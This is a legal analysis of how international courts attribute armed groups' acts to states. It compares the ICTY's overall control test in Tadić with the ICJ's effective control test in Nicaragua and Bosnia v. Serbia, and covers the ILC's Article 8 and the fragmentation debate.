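Tadić could be guilty of grave breaches only if the conflict was international and his victims were "protected persons". The Fourth Geneva Convention defines these as people in the hands of a party to the conflict of which they are not nationals. Tadić and his victims were arguably all Bosnian nationals.

The judges' finding about control also meant that the victims were in the hands of a foreign state, because the Bosnian Serb army was in effect a Yugoslav organ. Everyone involved may still have held the old Yugoslav nationality, since Bosnia did not pass its own citizenship law until October 1992. The judges held that allegiance and diplomatic protection mattered more than formal nationality, particularly in an ethnic war that was creating new states. The victims neither owed allegiance to Belgrade nor had its protection.

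The appeal judges then convicted Tadić on nine more counts. The trial judges had rejected six of these solely because they held that the law on grave breaches did not apply. The other three concerned the killing of five men in the village of Jaskići, where the appeal judges disagreed with the trial judges about what the evidence proved. One of these three was also for a grave breach, according to the ICTY's summary of the appeal, *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic* (1999).

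The effect on Tadić's punishment was smaller. The trial judges had imposed concurrent sentences of up to 20 years, and his final sentence was also 20 years. He left prison in 2008.

### Do the precedents support overall control?

In 2006 Milanović called the appeal judgment "simply wrong" about state responsibility and argued that the four cases it cited did not support overall control. Cassese replied that Milanović was wrong. They argued mainly about two of the cases, Yeager and Loizidou v. Turkey. The latter concerned Turkey's control of territory in northern Cyprus.

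In Yeager, two revolutionary guards made an American couple leave their home in Iran in February 1979. Guards held them in a Hilton hotel for three days, and others searched them at the airport and took their money. Milanović argues that Iran was responsible because it had let the guards do the work of police and customs officers. Under a separate rule of attribution, a state is responsible for people who exercise governmental authority in the absence of officials, and a court does not have to measure the state's control over them.

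Cassese points out that the Claims Tribunal attributed the guards' own acts to Iran, rather than holding Iran responsible for failing to prevent them. He adds that the tribunal found the guards had acted on Iran's behalf, in substance considered them to be under its control, and never required proof of specific instructions. He admits that some passages of the decision can be read differently.

Milanović's argument is stronger. The Claims Tribunal found that the guards were acting for the new government "or at least exercised elements of governmental authority", and it held that Iran could not both tolerate this exercise of authority and deny responsibility for it. Even on Cassese's reading, the case does not establish overall control, because the tribunal did not ask whether Iran had helped to plan or coordinate what the guards did. It presumed that Iran was responsible because its government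 must have known of the operations and had not specifically objected, and it left Iran to prove that it could not control the guards.

Cassese listed the other two cases in support, but neither side analysed them in this exchange. In Stephens, a member of an irregular auxiliary force of the Mexican army killed an American during a civil war. He had no uniform or insignia, but the US-Mexican claims commission attributed the killing to Mexico and, as the ICTY's judges noted, did not ask whether anyone had ordered it. The case shows that specific instructions are not always necessary. But the man was serving alongside Mexico's own army in Mexico, so the commission had no reason to decide how much control a government needs over a separate force abroad. Milanović's criticism therefore applies to this case too.

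The Düsseldorf court's September 1997 judgment in the Jorgić case is much closer. Nikola Jorgić was a Bosnian Serb on trial in Germany for crimes in the same war. The court held that the conflict was still international after 19 May 1992 because of the close interconnection (*Verflechtung*) between the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb forces. At the end of May, Belgrade was still paying officers in Bosnia and sending weapons and vehicles, and the Bosnian Serb headquarters had a liaison office in Belgrade. The court did not ask whether Belgrade had ordered particular crimes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the judgment in April 1999 without specifically discussing this point.

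Cassese is right to count Jorgić as support for using the overall control test to classify conflicts. But the German judges were trying one man and did not have to decide whether Yugoslavia was responsible for his crimes. The case therefore supports using the test for state responsibility only if classification and state responsibility require the same test, and the ICTY's critics reject that assumption.

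Together, the cases undermine the claim that courts had always required specific instructions, but they do not show that courts had already settled on material support combined with help in military planning as the test of state responsibility. The appeal judges largely devised that test themselves, much as the ICJ had devised effective control without citing practice.

### Judge Shahabuddeen's narrower route

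The ICTY could perhaps have reached the same verdict without disputing *Nicaragua*. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who presided over the appeal, agreed that the conflict was international but was "unclear about the necessity to challenge *Nicaragua*". In his separate opinion, he argued that the tribunal only had to decide whether Yugoslavia was using force against Bosnia through the Bosnian Serb army.

He thought *Nicaragua* supplied that answer, because the ICJ had counted the arming and training of the contras as a use of force by the United States. Yugoslavia had established, equipped, supplied and maintained the Bosnian Serb army and paid its officers, so it was using force against Bosnia, and the two states were in armed conflict. Since a state can use force without violating the laws of war, the judges did not have to decide whether Yugoslavia was responsible for the army's violations.

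Shahabuddeen suggested that effective control could be a flexible test, so that a given degree of control might be enough for one purpose but not for another. He reserved his position on overall control and was willing to reconsider *Nicaragua* in a suitable case. He also mentioned a possible alternative to attribution, under which a state that chooses to use force through an armed group might have to take due care that the group does not commit atrocities.

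Cassese objected that Shahabuddeen had misread the ICJ. In his view, the ICJ held the United States responsible for what its own officials did when they armed and trained the contras, and did not treat the contras' fighting as American force. Cassese also thought Shahabuddeen's reading would be illogical, because it would take less control to make a state responsible for unlawful force, one of the gravest wrongs in international law, than for some violations of the laws of war.

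Paragraph 116 of the ICJ's judgment shows that Cassese is right about what the court held. But this does not refute Shahabuddeen's main argument. If arming and training a rebel army is itself a use of force against another state, then Yugoslavia was using force against Bosnia, whether or not the Bosnian Serbs' attacks were attributable to it.

Connecting that conflict to Tadić is harder. The ICJ had described the fighting between the contras and Nicaragua's government as internal, but applied the rules on international conflicts to the United States' actions. Shahabuddeen explained that the contras were also fighting on their own behalf. Bosnia might likewise have had an internal and an international conflict at the same time. A court would then have to decide which one Tadić's crimes belonged to and explain why his victims were in Yugoslavia's hands. The majority could answer both questions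 because it treated the Bosnian Serb army as a Yugoslav organ. Shahabuddeen's argument about force does not answer them by itself, although a test designed only for humanitarian law might have answered them without deciding when states are responsible for armed groups.

### The tribunal keeps its test

Later appeal judges at the ICTY followed the majority. At the trial of Zlatko Aleksovski, a Bosnian Croat who had run a prison, most of the judges had looked for specific instructions from a foreign state. According to extracts in the IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, the Appeals Chamber held in March 2000 that overall control was the applicable law and required judges to assess all the elements of control together. The IRMCT is the UN body that took over the tribunal's remaining work.

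The judges in *Aleksovski* acknowledged that overall control was "not as rigorous" as the ICJ's test, but justified it by the Fourth Geneva Convention's aim of protecting civilians as far as possible. That aim is a good reason to classify a conflict as international, since more rules then protect the people caught up in it. But the judges in *Tadić* had presented the test as part of the general law of state responsibility, and protecting civilians is a weaker reason to hold a government responsible for crimes it did not order.

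The Appeals Chamber's Čelebići judgment of February 2001 made the test easier to meet. It held that a state could have overall control of armed forces that made "autonomous choices of means and tactics", as long as they took part in a common strategy with the state. This makes it harder to distinguish forces that a state controls from its allies, whom the *Tadić* judges had tried to exclude.

In the Čelebići case, lawyers also asked the Appeals Chamber to follow the ICJ instead of its own earlier ruling. The judges answered that the tribunal was an autonomous court and that neither it nor the ICJ ranked above the other. They would take the ICJ's decisions into account but could, after careful consideration, reach a different conclusion.

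## The International Law Commission's answer, 2000 to 2006

By early 2001 the ICJ and the ICTY each had its own test, and neither had to follow the other's. The International Law Commission was well placed to settle the matter because it was independent of both courts and was still working on its articles on state responsibility when the *Tadić* appeal judgment came out in 1999.

### Why courts rely on the articles

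The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's 34 members, who serve as individual experts, not government representatives. The Commission writes down customary law, which it calls codification, and proposes improvements to it, which it calls progressive development. Pellet, a French law professor and member of the Commission, traces the work on state responsibility to a League of Nations committee in 1927 (Pellet 2001). The Commission adopted its articles on state responsibility by consensus on 31 May 2001.

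The Commission's articles never became a treaty. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2001, which Tams (2002) quotes, only "takes note" of them and "commends them to the attention of Governments". Governments have repeatedly put off deciding whether to negotiate a convention, so the text of Article 8 does not itself bind any state.

Courts still rely on the articles because customary law binds states without a treaty, and courts need to establish what that law is. The Commission had decades to survey a century of arbitral awards and diplomatic correspondence, which judges deciding one dispute can't easily do. It also asked governments for comments and explained each article in a commentary. Courts have cited the articles so often that in 2019 the United Nations published a compilation of the decisions, arranged by article.

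The articles are therefore evidence of the law, as an ICJ judgment is, and they can be wrong. The Commission has long accepted that codification and progressive development are hard to tell apart. A court that cites Article 8 as custom should check what the Commission based it on.

### Instructions, direction or control

Article 8 makes a state responsible for what private people do if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control "in carrying out the conduct". Any one of the three is enough, but the closing words require it to relate to the act that did the harm. If a government controls most of what a militia does, but not the raid in which it killed civilians, the article does not cover the killings.

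Instructions are the simplest case, as when a government recruits auxiliaries who never formally join its army, sends "volunteers" to a neighbouring country or gives someone a mission abroad. According to the commentary, the task need not be one that governments normally perform.

Direction and control can cover cases in which nobody can prove an order. Under paragraph 3 of the Commission's commentary, conduct is attributable to the state only if the state directed or controlled "the specific operation" and the conduct was an integral part of it. Conduct that was only loosely connected with the operation and escaped the state's control is not attributable.

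The difference between instructions and control matters most when people disobey. Suppose a government hires a group to guard a pipeline abroad, and the guards torture a trespasser. If the government only gave lawful instructions, it generally does not bear the risk that the guards will carry them out unlawfully. A court would ask whether the torture was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the government had effective control over the guards' conduct, it is responsible even if they ignored a particular instruction.

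The ICTY had been stricter. In its example, a state that hires a private detective to guard a diplomat is responsible if the detective mistreats him. Cassese defended this by analogy with Article 7, which makes a state responsible for officials who exceed their authority. He thought the article expressed a general principle that also covered private people working for a state. But the Commission had expressly limited Article 7 to state organs and bodies with governmental powers, and left unauthorised conduct by anyone else to other articles, including Article 8.

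Under the commentary, a company's conduct does not become the state's merely because the state owns the company or created it by a special law. The Commission cited a claim before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal about a state-owned oil company that had in effect seized property. Nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure, so the tribunal did not attribute it to Iran. A company's conduct can be attributed to the state if the company exercises public powers, or if the state uses its control of the company specifically to bring about a particular result.

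### What the Commission did with the two rulings

The Commission described both rulings in its commentary. It quoted *Nicaragua* at length and concluded from it that general dependence and support are not enough for attribution.

Its summary of the case was partly inaccurate. It stated that the ICJ had attributed some of the contras' own acts to the United States, but the private attackers whose acts the Court attributed were the CIA's UCLAs. It also merged passages from paragraphs 109 and 115, so it did not help readers work out whether *Nicaragua* contained one test or two.

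The Commission then quoted the ICTY's definition of overall control but distinguished *Tadić* because the ICTY tries individuals and the question in that case was which rules of humanitarian law applied, not whether a state was responsible. It added that, "in any event", whether a state had enough control is "a matter for appreciation in each case".

Cassese called that last remark "Solomonic" and complained that the Commission had taken no clear position and had relied on *Nicaragua* alone. In his view, the ICJ had announced a test without evidence and the Commission had repeated it, so the ICJ could then cite the Commission as proof that the test was customary law, as it did in 2007.

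These complaints conflict, since adopting *Nicaragua* is itself a position. The commentary clearly requires a state to control the specific operation, which rules out overall control however much depends on the facts of each case. *Third report on subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (Jalloh, 2025), a study for the Commission of how judges use earlier decisions and other aids to finding the law, also concludes that the Commission essentially disagreed with the ICTY.

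The Commission did not settle how much control over the operation is enough. Cassese asked how a court should apply Article 8 to the Srebrenica massacre, which he described as lasting a week. The commentary does not make clear what else a court would need to find if nobody could show that Belgrade had given orders, so his criticism is fair on this point.

He is also partly right about the evidence. For acts done on a state's instructions, the Commission cited awards from the 1920s and 1930s, including some on German sabotage in the United States during the First World War. But in paragraph 3 it cited nothing for the requirement that the state control the specific operation, and the discussion that follows relies on *Nicaragua*.

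Cassese thought the Commission should have acknowledged that the precedents collected in *Tadić* did not require specific instructions. Other parts of the commentary suggest that the Commission read those precedents differently. It used *Yeager* to illustrate Article 9, the separate rule on people who exercise governmental authority in the absence of officials, and cited *Stephens* as an example of conduct that a state had authorised. But it also mentioned *Yeager* in a footnote on control, and it never explained why these cases did not support overall control. It also did not answer the ICTY's claim that classifying a conflict and holding a state responsible must "logically" depend on the same test.

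Jalloh, a member of the Commission, conceded in 2025 that it could have re-examined state practice more thoroughly than either court had. He thought this might have helped to reconcile the courts' positions and would have weakened Cassese's criticism. A fuller survey might still have favoured effective control. But Article 8 adds little independent support for that test, because so much of its commentary on control comes from the ICJ judgment that adopted the test.

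### Two presidents address the General Assembly

Meanwhile, the ICJ's judges were worried about conflicting rulings in general, as well as about attribution. By Jalloh's count, the number of international courts and tribunals grew from about five at the start of the 1990s to at least twelve by the end. The ICJ's presidents discussed the risk of conflict in their annual speeches to the General Assembly in 1999 and 2000.

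Stephen Schwebel, the American judge in *Nicaragua*, was president of the ICJ in October 1999. He thought that more international courts would probably mean more disputes settled by law, and that no serious conflicts between them had yet appeared. As a precaution, he suggested letting other tribunals ask the ICJ for advisory opinions on points that mattered to the unity of international law.

An advisory opinion is a non-binding answer to a legal question. Under the UN Charter, only the Security Council, the General Assembly and bodies that the Assembly has authorised can ask for one. Schwebel therefore proposed that the Council could request opinions on behalf of tribunals it had created, such as the ICTY. The Assembly might do the same for courts outside the UN.

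His successor, Gilbert Guillaume, was more worried. In October 2000 he told the Assembly's legal committee that the spread of courts allowed litigants to shop for the most favourable one, and that some courts might tailor their decisions to attract cases. He was especially concerned about the prospect of conflicting judgments. Judges had tried to avoid contradicting one another but were not obliged to do so.

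One of his examples was *Tadić*. He regretted that the ICTY had rejected the ICJ's test and put forward "a new interpretation of international law" on state responsibility. He warned of a "loss of overall control", which sounds like a dig at the ICTY, though he may not have meant it as one. His point about forum shopping had little to do with the case, because Tadić had not chosen to be tried in The Hague and the ICTY did not compete for defendants.

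Guillaume wanted governments to ask, before creating another court, whether an existing one could do the work. He urged judges to keep up with one another's case law. Like Schwebel, he wanted other tribunals to seek advisory opinions from the ICJ through the Security Council or the General Assembly.

Neither body set up a procedure for this, and the ICTY closed without ever putting a question to the ICJ. One difficulty was that diplomats would have had to vote on whether to send a judge's question, possibly while the defendant was in detention. Another was that, on attribution, the ICTY would have been asking the ICJ to review criticism of the ICJ's own test. An opinion might have produced a single rule, but judges who already thought *Nicaragua* was wrong had little reason to consult the ICJ.

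When the UN and Sierra Leone set up another war crimes court in 2002, its statute required the appeal judges to be guided by the appeal decisions of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. This was an attempt to keep the case law consistent, but it directed the new court to the judges who had decided *Tadić* rather than to the ICJ.

Guillaume's appeal to the judges found more agreement, at least in principle. In the Čelebići judgment, four months after his speech, the ICTY's appeal judges quoted Shahabuddeen's view that the need for consistency "does not stop at the frontiers of the Tribunal", but they declined to follow the ICJ.

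### Two readings of one rule

The Commission took up the wider problem in 2002, when it formed a study group on the fragmentation of international law. Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish lawyer who chaired the group from 2003, finalised its long report in 2006. The Commission's shorter set of conclusions recorded that some commentators feared conflicting case law and the erosion of general international law, while others saw a mainly technical problem. At the General Assembly's debate that autumn, Germany's representative said that everyone felt uneasy but that it was hard to say exactly why, according to a United Nations press release.

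In paragraphs 49 to 52 of his report, Koskenniemi used *Nicaragua* and *Tadić* to illustrate a conflict between an earlier and a later interpretation of the same general rule, without saying which was right. The ICTY had argued that the ICJ was wrong about the general rule of attribution, not that humanitarian law or the war in Yugoslavia had a special one.

Koskenniemi contrasted this with a court that accepts the general rule but claims an exception to it. His example was how human rights bodies treat reservations, the conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. *Loizidou*, another of Guillaume's examples from 2000, is similar. Turkey had accepted the European Court of Human Rights' jurisdiction on terms meant to exclude northern Cyprus. In 1995, at an earlier stage of the case, the court struck out the territorial limit and held Turkey to the rest of its acceptance. It justified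 this by the special character of the European Convention, and acknowledged that the ICJ worked differently. Guillaume had presented *Loizidou* and *Tadić* as examples of the same danger, but under Koskenniemi's classification they are different kinds of conflict.

An exception leaves the general rule in place. Both courts can be right, each in its own field, and a lawyer can advise a government by asking which field its case belongs to. Under a familiar maxim, the special rule normally prevails over the general one. None of this helps when two courts disagree about the general rule itself. At most one reading can be correct, and a later judgment does not repeal an earlier one by another court.

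The report identified two harms. States and individuals cannot be sure in advance what the law requires, and their rights depend on which court hears the case. Two governments could give identical help to identical rebel groups, and only one might be held responsible for the rebels' crimes. The report concluded that either states must adopt a new rule or the courts must coordinate their decisions. Jalloh considers a new rule on attribution unrealistic.

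The report is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2001 commentary, which distinguished *Tadić* from *Nicaragua* because both the legal issues and the facts were different. Five years later, the Commission's study group treated the cases as two institutions interpreting the law differently on analogous facts. The report is more faithful to what the ICTY's judges wrote, since they insisted that both courts faced the same question about attribution. The commentary better fits what they had to decide, which was only whether the conflict was international. Later judges who follow the commentary can keep overall control for classifying conflicts and effective control for state responsibility, but those who accept the ICTY's account of its own reasoning have to choose between the two tests.

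The study group did not try to make that choice. It treated differing interpretations by separate courts as outside its subject and concentrated on conflicts between rules, which the law of treaties already had techniques for handling. Critics thought this was a missed opportunity, and the Commission later returned to the question of conflicting decisions. In May 2025 it provisionally adopted a text on precedent, which the international law blog EJIL: Talk! describes on its page *United Nations International Law Commission*. Under that text, courts may follow earlier decisions on the same or similar issues, but those decisions are not normally binding precedent.

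## Bosnia v. Serbia (2007): the International Court keeps its test

The ICJ responded to the ICTY in its judgment of 26 February 2007, nearly fourteen years after Bosnia brought its case. Bosnia alleged genocide across the whole country. The judges accepted that there had been massive killings of Bosnian Muslims in many places, but they were convinced only in the case of Srebrenica in July 1995 that the killers meant to destroy part of the group, the intent that distinguishes genocide from other mass murder. They then had to decide whether that genocide was an act of Serbia, which in 1995 formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia with Montenegro.

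The Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, but no clause expressly forbids a state to commit it. The International Court of Justice inferred the ban from the duty to prevent, since it would be "paradoxical" if a state had to stop others from committing genocide but could commit it through its own officials. Morgan-Foster and Savoie report that several judges disagreed and thought only individuals could commit the crime. Some of these judges still accepted that a state can be responsible for genocide if the individuals' acts are attributable to it.

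### Armed Activities (2005)

The Court had already ruled on one foreign-backed rebel group since *Tadić*, in *Armed Activities* (December 2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Uganda for invading its territory and supporting rebels there. The Court held Uganda responsible for what its own soldiers did. Uganda had also trained and supported Jean-Pierre Bemba's Movement for the Liberation of the Congo, but the judges found no evidence that it controlled how Bemba used this help, so they did not attribute the rebels' conduct to Uganda. On this point they cited *Nicaragua* and did not discuss *Tadić*.

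Uganda was still responsible for supporting the rebels, because that support broke the rules against the use of force and intervention. Its army also occupied the district of Ituri, so it was responsible for failing to prevent abuses there by rebel groups acting on their own account. The Court could therefore decide the case without addressing the ICTY's overall control test. In 2007 it had to address the test because Bosnia's lawyers relied on it.

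### Were the killers part of the Yugoslav state?

In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice first considered official status (paragraphs 385 to 389). It found no proof that the Yugoslav army took part in the Srebrenica massacre or that political leaders in Belgrade helped to plan it. There was much evidence that the army had fought alongside the Bosnian Serbs in earlier years, but that did not make it a participant in the massacre.

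Bosnia argued that the Bosnian Serb officers were themselves Yugoslav officers. An office in Belgrade, the 30th Personnel Centre, handled pay, promotions and pensions for some of them, and in June 1994 Belgrade processed the promotion of their commander, Ratko Mladić, to colonel general. Serbia replied that Belgrade had merely verified a promotion that the Bosnian Serb authorities had decided. It was also unclear whether Mladić was one of the officers the centre handled. The judges accepted that Belgrade paid some of the officers, but found that this did not by itself make them Yugoslav organs, because the president of Republika Srpska appointed them to their commands and they answered to its leaders.

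The Court also had to decide whether the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit, were part of the Serbian state. A video showed members of the unit murdering six Muslim prisoners near Srebrenica, and two intercepted messages described the unit as part of Serbia's interior ministry. But Bosnian Serb police officials had sent the messages, and neither was addressed to Belgrade. The Court could not find that the Scorpions were an official Serbian unit in mid-1995, regardless of their status in 1991.

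After a Belgrade television channel broadcast the video in June 2005, the government of Serbia and Montenegro declared that those who ordered and carried out the Srebrenica killings had represented neither Serbia nor Montenegro but "an undemocratic regime of terror and death". Bosnia treated this as an admission, but the judges considered it a political statement with no legal effect.

The Court then considered complete dependence (paragraphs 390 to 395) and confirmed that a group without official status can count as a state organ if it is merely the state's instrument. Otherwise, a government could escape responsibility by acting through a group whose independence was fictitious. But the Court called such cases exceptional and found that Republika Srpska and its army did not qualify. They could not have carried out their most important military activities without Yugoslav support, but their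 leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which showed "some qualified, but real, margin of independence".

This test is very demanding. Hardly any armed group with its own political leaders agrees with its backer about everything, and a group that cannot fight without foreign help can still fail it. The finding also concerned only July 1995, and the Court did not decide whether the Bosnian Serb army had been completely dependent on Belgrade in May 1992, when Yugoslavia created it out of its own forces.

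### Did Belgrade direct the massacre?

Serbia would have been responsible if its officials had ordered or controlled the killings, even if the army was not a Yugoslav organ. The Court called this a "completely separate issue" from the army's status (paragraph 397). Bosnia had to prove that Belgrade gave instructions, or exercised effective control, for each operation in which the violations occurred, but it did not have to show that the army depended on Belgrade in general.

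Bosnia objected that genocide consists of many acts in different places over a long time, and asked the judges to assess Belgrade's control over the campaign as a whole. They refused, because the rules of attribution are the same for every kind of wrong, however grave, unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule.

Much of the evidence came from two studies published in 2002. The Netherlands Institute for War Documentation concluded that Belgrade knew the Bosnian Serbs intended to attack Srebrenica. It reported that Dutch military intelligence and another Western service believed the July operations were coordinated with Belgrade. But it found no evidence that Yugoslav soldiers or security agents had helped prepare the executions, and thought everything pointed to a decision by the Bosnian Serb general staff. A CIA study found indications that Yugoslav or Serbian units may have joined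 the battle for the town, but no such indications for the massacres that followed.

The International Court of Justice concluded that some members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided to kill the men of Srebrenica without instructions from Belgrade and outside its effective control. They made the decision shortly before the killings, most of which took place between 13 and 16 July. Lord Owen, a former peace negotiator, and Wesley Clark, an American general, had given evidence about President Slobodan Milošević's hold over the Bosnian Serbs. The judges thought this evidence showed influence, not control.

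The result depended partly on what counts as an operation. The Court's test can be met by control over the operation "in the course of which" a crime is committed, and the capture of Srebrenica and the killing of its men could be seen as a single operation. The judges mostly looked for a link between Belgrade and the executions. Even if they had treated the capture and the killings as one operation, Bosnia would have had to show that Belgrade controlled the attack, rather than just coordinated with the army that carried it out.

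The standard of proof was also high. Bosnia proposed the balance of probabilities, but the judges had to be "fully convinced" both that the crimes had occurred and that they were attributable to Serbia.

### Why the Court rejected overall control

The Court answered *Tadić* in six paragraphs (402 to 407). It first said that the ICTY tried individuals, so the tribunal had not needed to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. The Court relied heavily on the tribunal's findings about the crimes but gave less weight to its views on general international law. Cassese notes that the Court was largely adopting a point Shahabuddeen had made in his separate opinion in *Tadić*. This point is a good reason to give the tribunal's ruling less authority, but it doesn't show that the ruling was wrong.

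The Court had a stronger argument against the ICTY's claim that logic requires the same test for classifying a conflict and for deciding state responsibility. It said these are different problems. A government may send enough weapons, money and military planners to turn a civil war into a war between two states, and still have nothing to do with a massacre by a local unit. A court can therefore call the war international and, without contradiction, deny that the massacre was that government's act. The Court added that overall control "may well" be a suitable test for classifying conflicts, but did not decide the point.

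Cassese called this a "gracious concession" and thought the ICJ should have proved from judicial precedents and state practice that the ICTY was wrong to use the same test for both problems. But the ICTY had defended this step mainly by logic, so the ICJ only had to show that it did not follow. Cassese is right that showing that does not establish which test applies to state responsibility under customary law.

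The Court's other objection was that overall control stretches the connection between a state's officials and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". It based this on the principle that a state is responsible only for its own conduct. But the rules of attribution determine what counts as a state's own conduct. A judge who accepted overall control would say that an army under such control acts for the state, so the principle cannot settle which test is correct. Cassese rightly complained that the argument "begs the question".

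The Court was choosing where a state's responsibility should end. In its view, a state is responsible for a group's wrong only if the group is nothing more than the state's instrument or the state's officials had a part in that particular wrong. This limit is reasonable, but the judges presented it as settled custom, relying on *Nicaragua* and the ILC's articles without going through the precedents that the ICTY had collected.

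### The same facts under three tests

The table applies each test to the main findings about Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs. The ICJ applied complete dependence and effective control. The overall control column is inferred from the ICTY's definition, because the ICJ rejected that test without applying it to Srebrenica.

| Evidence in the 2007 judgment | Complete dependence | Effective control | Overall control (inference) |
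|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade paid some Bosnian Serb officers | Not enough, since they answered to Republika Srpska | No link to the killings | Counts as support |
| Republika Srpska could not carry out its most important operations without Yugoslav support | Strong evidence, but short of total dependence | No link to the killings | Meets the requirement of support |
| A Belgrade office administered some of the officers, and the two armies had fought together before 1995 | Shows close ties, mainly in earlier years | No proof that the Yugoslav army joined the massacre | Suggests a role in organising the army |
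| Two intelligence services believed that the July 1995 operations were coordinated with Belgrade | Allies also coordinate | Concerns the attack more than the executions | Probably the most important evidence, if a court accepts it |
| Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs disagreed over strategy | Shows real independence | Little bearing | Weakens the case, but does not rule out control |
| Nobody proved that Belgrade ordered or directed the massacre | No order necessary | Decisive against attribution | No order necessary |
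| **Result** | **Not Serbia's act** | **Not Serbia's act** | **Probably Serbia's act** |

Under the effective control test, Bosnia loses unless it proves that Belgrade directed the killings. Under the overall control test, a court would look at Belgrade's role in the Bosnian Serb army's general military activity. If that role amounted to overall control, the killings would be attributed to Serbia even if Belgrade had forbidden them.

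The result under overall control is only probable, because the ICTY's finding concerned 1992. By July 1995 Belgrade had blockaded Republika Srpska and fallen out with its leaders. A court would need evidence that Belgrade was still helping to organise, coordinate or plan the army's operations. The ICJ mentioned the two intelligence services' conclusion but did not adopt it. It accepted from intercepted conversations that Milošević and the Bosnian Serb president, Radovan Karadžić, had shared the Bosnian Serbs' official war aims of May 1992, but one would expect allies to share aims too.

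Genocide raises another difficulty because it requires an intent to destroy a group. The judges wrote that any instructions from Belgrade would have had to be given with that intent. Under overall control, Bosnia could have argued that the killers' intent became Serbia's along with their acts, as it would for soldiers in Serbia's own army. A court might still hesitate to find a state responsible for committing a genocide that none of its officials had intended. The ICTY did not face this problem in *Tadić*, which was about war crimes and crimes against humanity.

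### What Serbia was responsible for

The judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide. They rejected the claims of conspiracy and incitement by the same vote, and the claim of complicity by eleven votes to four.

Serbia could have been complicit without controlling the killers, but only if it had helped them while knowing that they intended to destroy the group. The International Court of Justice left open whether an accomplice must also share that intent. The Court had little doubt that the killers had used resources from Belgrade, whose aid continued during the massacre. But it was not convinced that the Yugoslav authorities knew, when they supplied the aid, that genocide was imminent or under way. Judges Kenneth Keith and Mohamed Bennouna, who had agreed that Serbia did not commit genocide, dissented on this point.

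The Court found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, but failing to stop the genocide is not in itself a breach. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved, which depends partly on distance and on its political and other links with them. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, but the state breaches it only if genocide follows.

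Yugoslavia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Convention. Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the danger once the Bosnian Serbs decided to take Srebrenica. On 14 July, during the killings, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, met Milošević and pressed him to arrange access for the Red Cross and the UN refugee agency. Clark testified that Milošević later told him he had warned Mladić "not to do this", but Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied saying so. The judges concluded that Belgrade had done nothing to avert the massacre, and rejected its claim to have been powerless.

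Belgrade's money and military links with the Bosnian Serbs thus helped make Serbia responsible for its own inaction, even though they had not been enough for attribution. The Court had also ordered Yugoslavia in April 1993 to ensure that armed groups under its "influence" did not commit genocide. By thirteen votes to two, the judges found that Serbia had violated the Court's orders.

The Court found by fourteen votes to one that Serbia had breached its duty to punish genocide. Serbia did not have to try the killers in its own courts, because the genocide took place outside its territory, but it had to cooperate with the ICTY. It had failed to hand over Mladić, who had spent long periods in Serbia. According to press reports that Serbia did not dispute, its foreign minister had said that the intelligence services knew where he was living. Serbia arrested him in May 2011 and sent him to The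 Hague.

Bosnia received no compensation, again by thirteen votes to two. To be compensated for the failure to prevent genocide, it had to show with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide by doing its duty, which nobody could show. That uncertainty defeated the claim for compensation, although Serbia could not escape the finding of breach by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. The judges considered their declaration that Serbia had broken the Convention to be appropriate satisfaction.

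The Court was less demanding in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in *Armed Activities*. It required Uganda to prove that injuries in occupied Ituri had not resulted from its failure to meet its duties as the occupying power. A duty to prevent can therefore lead to compensation, but an occupier is in a very different position from a government that influences an army across the border.

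The duty to prevent filled only part of the gap left by the strict test. It covered a government that had influence but not control, and that knew of a risk but not of a plan. But it applied only to Srebrenica, because the judges had not found genocide anywhere else in Bosnia. They also declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from violating international law. Some treaties contain a similar duty, but its form varies, so each has to be interpreted separately. Where a treaty has no such duty, a finding that the conduct is not attributable to the state may end the case.

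### The dissent and the critics

Awn Al-Khasawneh, the Court's Jordanian vice-president, and Ahmed Mahiou, the judge Bosnia appointed for the case, voted to hold Serbia responsible for committing genocide. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007) disagrees with the majority about both the evidence and the law.

Bosnia had asked for complete copies of documents from Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council that Serbia had partly blacked out. The Court can call for documents and take formal note if a party refuses to produce them. It declined to call for these, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the ICTY. The Court said it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions from the gaps, but it drew none. Al-Khasawneh thought it should have shifted the burden of proof or relied more freely on inference. In the *Corfu Channel*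 case of 1949, the Court had allowed freer use of inference for a state that could not obtain direct proof because the events took place in territory under another state's exclusive control.

This is a serious objection to how the judges applied their test. Under effective control, a claimant has to prove what the other government told its proxies about a particular operation, and the best evidence is usually in that government's files. If the court will neither order the government to produce those files nor draw conclusions from a refusal, the test becomes much harder to meet than its wording suggests.

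Al-Khasawneh also thought the available evidence was enough. He pointed to Bildt's meetings with Milošević and Mladić during the takeover and massacre, which Karadžić did not know about, and concluded that Milošević was fully informed of what Mladić was doing. The meetings show that Milošević was in touch with Mladić and could influence him. They are weaker evidence that Milošević knew of the decision to kill the prisoners, and weaker still that he controlled the killings. Al-Khasawneh's evidence therefore seems to support complicity better than attribution under the majority's test.

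His legal argument was that the necessary degree of control should depend on what the state and the group are trying to achieve. The United States and the contras wanted to overthrow Nicaragua's government, which the contras could have attempted without killing civilians or prisoners, so it made sense to ask whether the United States had controlled the crimes. But when a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes, he thought it was too much to require control of each operation as well, because governments could then carry out criminal policies through proxies without being directly responsible.

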